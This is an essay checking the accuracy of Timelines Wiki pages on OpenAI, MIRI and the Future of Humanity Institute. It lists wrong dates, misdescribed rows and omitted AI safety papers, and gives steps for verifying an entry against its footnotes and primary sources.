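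In the July 2023 review, Naik also read Wikipedia's article on OpenAI and found most of its content in the timeline. He noted one small omission, the names "Dactyl" and "Shadow Hand" for OpenAI's robot hand, and left it to Sebastián Sánchez whether to add them. The page now has "Dactyl". Naik then asked ChatGPT to write a timeline of OpenAI. The result had wrong dates and contained nothing that the wiki's page lacked, so he counted the test as passed.

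Both comparisons look for missing events and would not catch a mistake in an existing row. Even for omissions, a chatbot that got dates wrong was a weak check. Comparing a timeline with ChatGPT's answers seems to have been a routine step, because Vipul (2023), in *Talk:Timeline of ChatGPT*, considered it for that page too and decided that the free version was no help. ChatGPT has since gained web search and a tool for writing research reports, so the same test would be much harder to pass now.

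In September 2024 Naik objected that the page had a row for Altman's firing but nothing about his return, which gave an "actively misleading picture". The row was accurate, but a reader relying on it would have thought that OpenAI had a new chief executive. Naik knew that the writers were still working on the page, and asked them to at least mention the return in the existing row. In the footnotes, the source for the firing has a retrieval date of 17 September 2024, and the source for the return has 1 October, the day after Naik's comment. The page therefore probably didn't mention the crisis until ten months after it happened, and then left out Altman's return for two weeks.

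Naik's other point that day was about Musk's departure from the board in February 2018. The reason listed in the row for that event is a possible conflict of interest with Tesla, which was developing AI for self-driving cars. The reason listed in a row for July 2023 is OpenAI's "profit-driven direction". Naik wanted both in the departure row, the first as the reason given at the time and the second as one that emerged later.

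Combining them would help, but the second reason is doubtful. OpenAI had no for-profit arm when Musk left. According to the page's rows, he had sought control of a for-profit OpenAI five months earlier, and he proposed merging it with Tesla in the month he left. OpenAI says he tried and failed to make it part of Tesla, Fortune reported. OpenAI is not a neutral source, but the emails fit its account better than the one in the 2023 row.

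The talk page has no review after October 2024, but about 60 of the timeline's footnotes have a retrieval date of 27 April 2026, which suggests a large update. Some of the new footnotes are poor. For example, the row for a funding round that closed on 31 March 2025 cites two pages that, according to other footnotes, the writers had read before the round closed, in September 2024 and February 2025.

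### The research papers on the talk page

The talk page also has a table of 53 rows that the writers removed from the timeline, nearly all about research papers from 2016 to 2020. A note invites readers to put back any that turn out to be relevant. Removing them made the timeline easier to read, but the selection is odd, because the main table still has a row for a 2018 graph theory paper on "constant arboricity spectral sparsifiers", while several papers on AI safety are only on the talk page.

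One of these is the October 2018 paper on iterated amplification, by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei. It proposes a way to train AI on problems too hard for people to judge directly, by building up the training signal from solutions to easier subproblems. It was still missing from the main table in June 2026. The timeline does include OpenAI's debate proposal of May 2018, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and a 2021 system that summarised books by first summarising short sections. Without the amplification paper, readers miss an earlier, more general version of the idea behind the book summaries.

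Another missing paper, from 10 July 2019, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety. Twelve days later, OpenAI announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Anyone studying how OpenAI weighed safety against commercial pressure would want to see the two together.

The timeline again includes the scaling laws paper of January 2020. The paper found that language models improve predictably with their size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. The relationship is a power law, so each doubling reduces the model's prediction error by about the same percentage. When Naik asked for coverage of the scaling hypothesis in October 2024, he pointed the writers to an essay by Gwern Branwen, who argued that OpenAI had bet on scale while DeepMind and others doubted it. The writers covered the essay, but the footnote for the restored paper dates only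 from April 2026. Until then, readers of the main table would have seen OpenAI's bet but not the measurements behind it, which its researchers published four months before GPT-3.

The April 2026 update also added a row on other laboratories' scepticism about scaling in early 2020. Its only footnote is Branwen's essay, so what Naik had called "Gwern's theory" now also appears as fact. The restored row on the scaling laws paper doesn't name the authors. Vipul's talk page lists ten, four of whom (Amodei, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan and Tom Brown) left for Anthropic within a year of publishing the paper.

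## How to check an entry before relying on it

Most of the errors on the MIRI and FHI pages are easy to find, because a row's own footnote or a neighbouring row contradicts it. The quickest checks come first:

1. Read the coverage note, if the page has one, and look at the date of the last row. Rows from after the period of systematic coverage are only what somebody happened to add.
2. Open the link in the footnote. The writer typed the footnote's title and date as well as the row, so the same mistake can be in both.
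3. Compare the title, author and date with the primary document.
4. Compare the description with the text of the document. This takes longest, and it matters most for rows about strategy or motives.
5. Sort by event type and look for missing events of the same type, especially after the last row.
6. Consult the revision history to see who changed the row and when. Rice works on his own computer, so the wiki's history shows his changes only in bulk. His commit history on GitHub has the smaller steps.

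### MIRI from 2022 to 2024

The MIRI page's coverage note gives a limit of November 2021, but the page has sixteen rows dated 2022 to 2024. The results below are for a version of the page whose newest footnote has a retrieval date of 10 September 2024. Hith kept working on the page that autumn, so some rows may have changed.

A reader can check four of the sixteen rows against MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) and other MIRI announcements. Three more rows conflict with their own footnotes or with other rows. Five of these seven rows have a fault.

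| Row | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022, Visible Thoughts bounty | Footnotes and other rows | Wrong date |
| July 2022, pause in the newsletter | MIRI's newsletter | Date holds |
| April 2023, change of leadership | MIRI's announcement | Wrong month |
| June 2023, Christiano's article | Its footnotes | Conflicting dates, and probably the wrong year |
| January 2024, strategy update | MIRI's newsletter | Wrong description |
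| April 2024, governance team | MIRI's newsletter | Holds |
| June 2024, Bensinger's response | Its footnote | Conflicting date and subject |

The January 2024 row has the most serious error. It describes MIRI's strategy update as emphasising "a shift towards more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation". MIRI was moving away from research, and told its newsletter readers that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change". It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI wrote in its end-of-2024 update that it began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began moving into communications and governance in 2023.

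A reader who opened the footnotes would catch this error. One is the April 2024 newsletter, which has the new priority near the top. The other dates the update to May 2024, four months after the date in the row. Another row on the page, for MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy, correctly describes a campaign to persuade the major powers to stop developing frontier AI. But that row's event type is Publication, so anyone who sorts for Strategy rows will find only the incorrect account.

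The error in the Visible Thoughts row is simpler. The project aimed to make language models easier to understand by training them to write out their thoughts, and MIRI offered $200,000 for a suitable dataset and another $1 million for one ten times larger. The page lists the announcement twice, under 29 November 2021 and 25 April 2022. The earlier row's footnote gives a retrieval date of 2 December 2021, so the post can't have first appeared the following April. The later row's footnote has another date, 25 April 2023. The table's order is also a clue, because the April row comes after rows for May and June.

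The wiki lists Paul Christiano's article "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer" under 19 June 2023, but both footnotes date it to 10 August 2023. The right year is probably 2022, since Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", a long list of ways advanced AI could end in catastrophe, came out on 5 June 2022, and a reply two weeks later would make sense. Anyone citing the row should first check the date on the article. The year matters because ChatGPT came out between the two possible dates, in November 2022, and changed the debate.

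The leadership row correctly lists Malo Bourgon as the new chief executive and Nate Soares as the new president, but it wrongly dates the change to April 2023. Its footnote cites MIRI's announcement from that October, in which MIRI said it had tried out the change from February and made it official in June. The big picture table still lists Soares as executive director from 2015 to the "present", an error Vipul Naik pointed out in September 2024.

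In the June 2024 row, Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticises Daniel Kokotajlo's reading of Leopold Aschenbrenner's views on AI. The title in the footnote, "Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness", suggests that Bensinger was answering Aschenbrenner directly. The footnote gives the date as 15 May 2023, more than a year before the row's date.

The April 2024 row matches MIRI's newsletter on the governance team's first two members, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, the plan to grow to between five and eight people by the end of the year, and the team's main tasks. The July 2022 row correctly records that the newsletter stopped then. Its claim that MIRI paused its "public communications" is harder to accept, because the next two rows are Yudkowsky's podcast interview in February 2023 and his article in Time that March.

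The other nine rows agree with their footnotes on dates, but their descriptions could still be wrong, as the one in the January 2024 row is. At least five of the sixteen rows are therefore faulty.

Looking for missing events turns up several more problems. The page has no Financial row after 2021, and no row for 6 December 2023, when Bourgon took part in an event at the US Senate, the kind of work MIRI was turning to. In his December 2024 review, Vipul Naik complained that the page doesn't explain why MIRI changed its focus around 2023. He thought ChatGPT's effect on the wider field was a major reason. He also had the impression that MIRI had closed its offices and become a remote organisation. If so, the page is missing the outcome of the relocation plans it covers in detail up to July 2021.

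This version's last row is for June 2024, when the Agent Foundations team, which worked on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, left MIRI. Readers need other sources for later events, the main ones being the governance team's research agenda, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and the December 2025 fundraiser.

### FHI after early 2018

The FHI page has no coverage note, so readers have to work out its limits from the rows and footnotes. Most of the footnotes for events after Rice's March 2018 version have retrieval dates in September or December 2024. Coverage of those years is thin. The page has one row for 2020, although Google Scholar has 496 mentions of FHI from that year, more than from any earlier year.

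The inclusion criteria on Timelines Wiki's FHI page cover every research fellow and every donation above roughly $10,000, but the last Staff row is from August 2016 and the last Financial row is from September 2017. FHI stayed open until April 2024, so the page has nothing on who funded its last six and a half years. The Donations List Website and the funders' own grant pages are better sources for that period.

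Many of the later dates are doubtful too. In at least five rows the date seems to come from an archived copy of a web page:

| Event in the row | Date of the row | Date of the archived copy |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the Governance of AI Program | February 2018 | 25 February 2018 |
| "Deciphering China's AI Dream" | 1 March 2018 | 5 March 2018 |
| "Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" | 1 January 2019 | 10 January 2019 |
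| "An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" | 1 February 2019 | 15 February 2019 |
| Expansion of the Research Scholars Programme | September 2022 | 15 September 2022 |

An archived copy of a web page shows only that the page existed by the date of the copy. The governance programme had started before February 2018, because the 2018 version of the Timelines Wiki page cites an FHI update of 19 January that reported the launch. The current page lists the launch twice, once under each date. The claim that the Research Scholars Programme, which trained new researchers, expanded is based on an archived copy of the programme's own web page. Without an announcement or an earlier copy to compare it with, a reader can't tell whether anything expanded that month.

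The remaining faults turned up in a search for rows that looked doubtful, so they can't be used to estimate the page's error rate. The clearest is in the January 2016 row, which gives the wrong title for the paper it describes. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is about the danger that one overconfident actor will go ahead with something that everyone else thinks unwise. The footnote gives that title correctly, but the row begins with "How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?", a paper that Bostrom wrote with Max Tegmark and that has its own row in 2005.

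Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* appears under 21 June 2010, and the footnote cites an Amazon listing. An Amazon listing gives the date of only one edition, which in this case is probably a reissue of a book from 2002.

Four later papers need more work before anyone relies on their rows:

- "QNRs", from August 2021, appears as "Quantitative National Risk Reports". The abbreviation suggests a paper by FHI's Eric Drexler about a language for intelligent machines. If so, the writer got both the full title and the subject wrong.
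- The row on a 2020 paper that ranked governments' measures against COVID-19 names four authors but doesn't connect any of them with FHI. The footnote has no authors at all.
- "Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" and "Truthful AI" have exact dates in August and September 2023, and Anders Sandberg is the only author named for either. Their footnotes consist of a short title and a retrieval date, which support neither the dates nor the authorship.

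A language model may not be to blame for mistakes like these. Naik complained that the MIRI page had a ChatGPT-like tone, but that isn't evidence that anyone used a language model to write it. At least one mistake is probably older than ChatGPT, since the Amazon footnote for *Anthropic Bias* dates from February 2018.

### Why FHI closed

The page gives two explanations for the institute's closure in April 2024. According to the big picture table, "internal challenges" in 2023, including a controversy over Bostrom, led to the closure. The controversy was about an offensive email he had written in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023. According to the row for the closure, Oxford shut the institute "due to administrative disagreements" and controversies about its research direction and affiliations.

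Both accounts could be partly true, but the big picture table presents the closure mainly as a result of what happened inside FHI, while the row presents it as the university's decision after a dispute. The closure came fifteen months after the apology, which is a reason to doubt that the email was the whole cause. The only footnote for the closure is a page titled "FHI: Future of Humanity Institute Has Shut Down", with no author or publisher. To rely on a claim about Oxford's motives, a reader would need at least a statement from Oxford.

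The natural source for FHI's side of its dispute with the university is the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), which has sections on the final years and on where the institute failed. Sandberg was on the staff, and he warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The report is stronger evidence of how the staff saw the dispute than of why the university acted as it did.

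The timeline's row for this report is also suspect. It dates the report to January 2024, three months before the closure, although Sandberg calls the report an epitaph. Whoever wrote the row may have misread the number "2024-1" on the cover as a month.

### Early rows that hold up, and how the wording changed

The same report supports many of the early rows. Sandberg gives the same dates as the timeline for the workshop on whole brain emulation (copying a brain into a computer) in 2007, the resulting "roadmap" in 2008, the start of the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, the arrivals of Armstrong and Dewey, and FHI's first two AI conferences. Rice wrote his version six years before the report came out, so he can't have copied these dates from it.

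A later row lists "Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends", by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, and the Future of Humanity Institute's publication list gives the same title and authors. On the MIRI page, the row for 30 March 2016 records that Malo Bourgon, until then a program management analyst, became chief operating officer. MIRI (2016) announced this on its blog the same day.

The FHI page's early coverage has gaps. It is meant to include every conference the institute organised or hosted, but it omits two that Sandberg considers important. One was the 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke and which Sandberg calls a milestone in building an academic community around the subject. The other was a September 2013 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as keynote speaker. The page also has no Financial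 row for the European Union's funding of ENHANCE, FHI's first major project, though it has one for the creation of the project's website.

Older versions of the FHI page on Timelines Wiki are sometimes better than the current one. The 2018 version of the row for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, recorded only that the book came out. The current row adds that it "becomes an influential text within FHI and broader academic circles", but the footnotes are still a bookshop listing and FHI's list of its own books, neither of which is evidence of influence.

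Other revisions removed caveats. In Timelines Wiki's older text, the 2018 row on a workshop about AI safety and blockchain ended with a warning that it was "unclear whether any output resulted". The current row omits this and calls the attendees "prominent". The older row on Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant stated that Open Philanthropy had recommended the money and that another body might have paid it. In the current row, Open Philanthropy "grants" the money, and the purpose changes from general support to expanding FHI's research capabilities "in existential risk and policy recommendations".

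The revisions also removed a useful outside opinion. In 2018 the row for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quoted Open Philanthropy's view that the book was FHI's "most significant output so far", with a footnote to the funder's grant page. The current row only summarizes the book.
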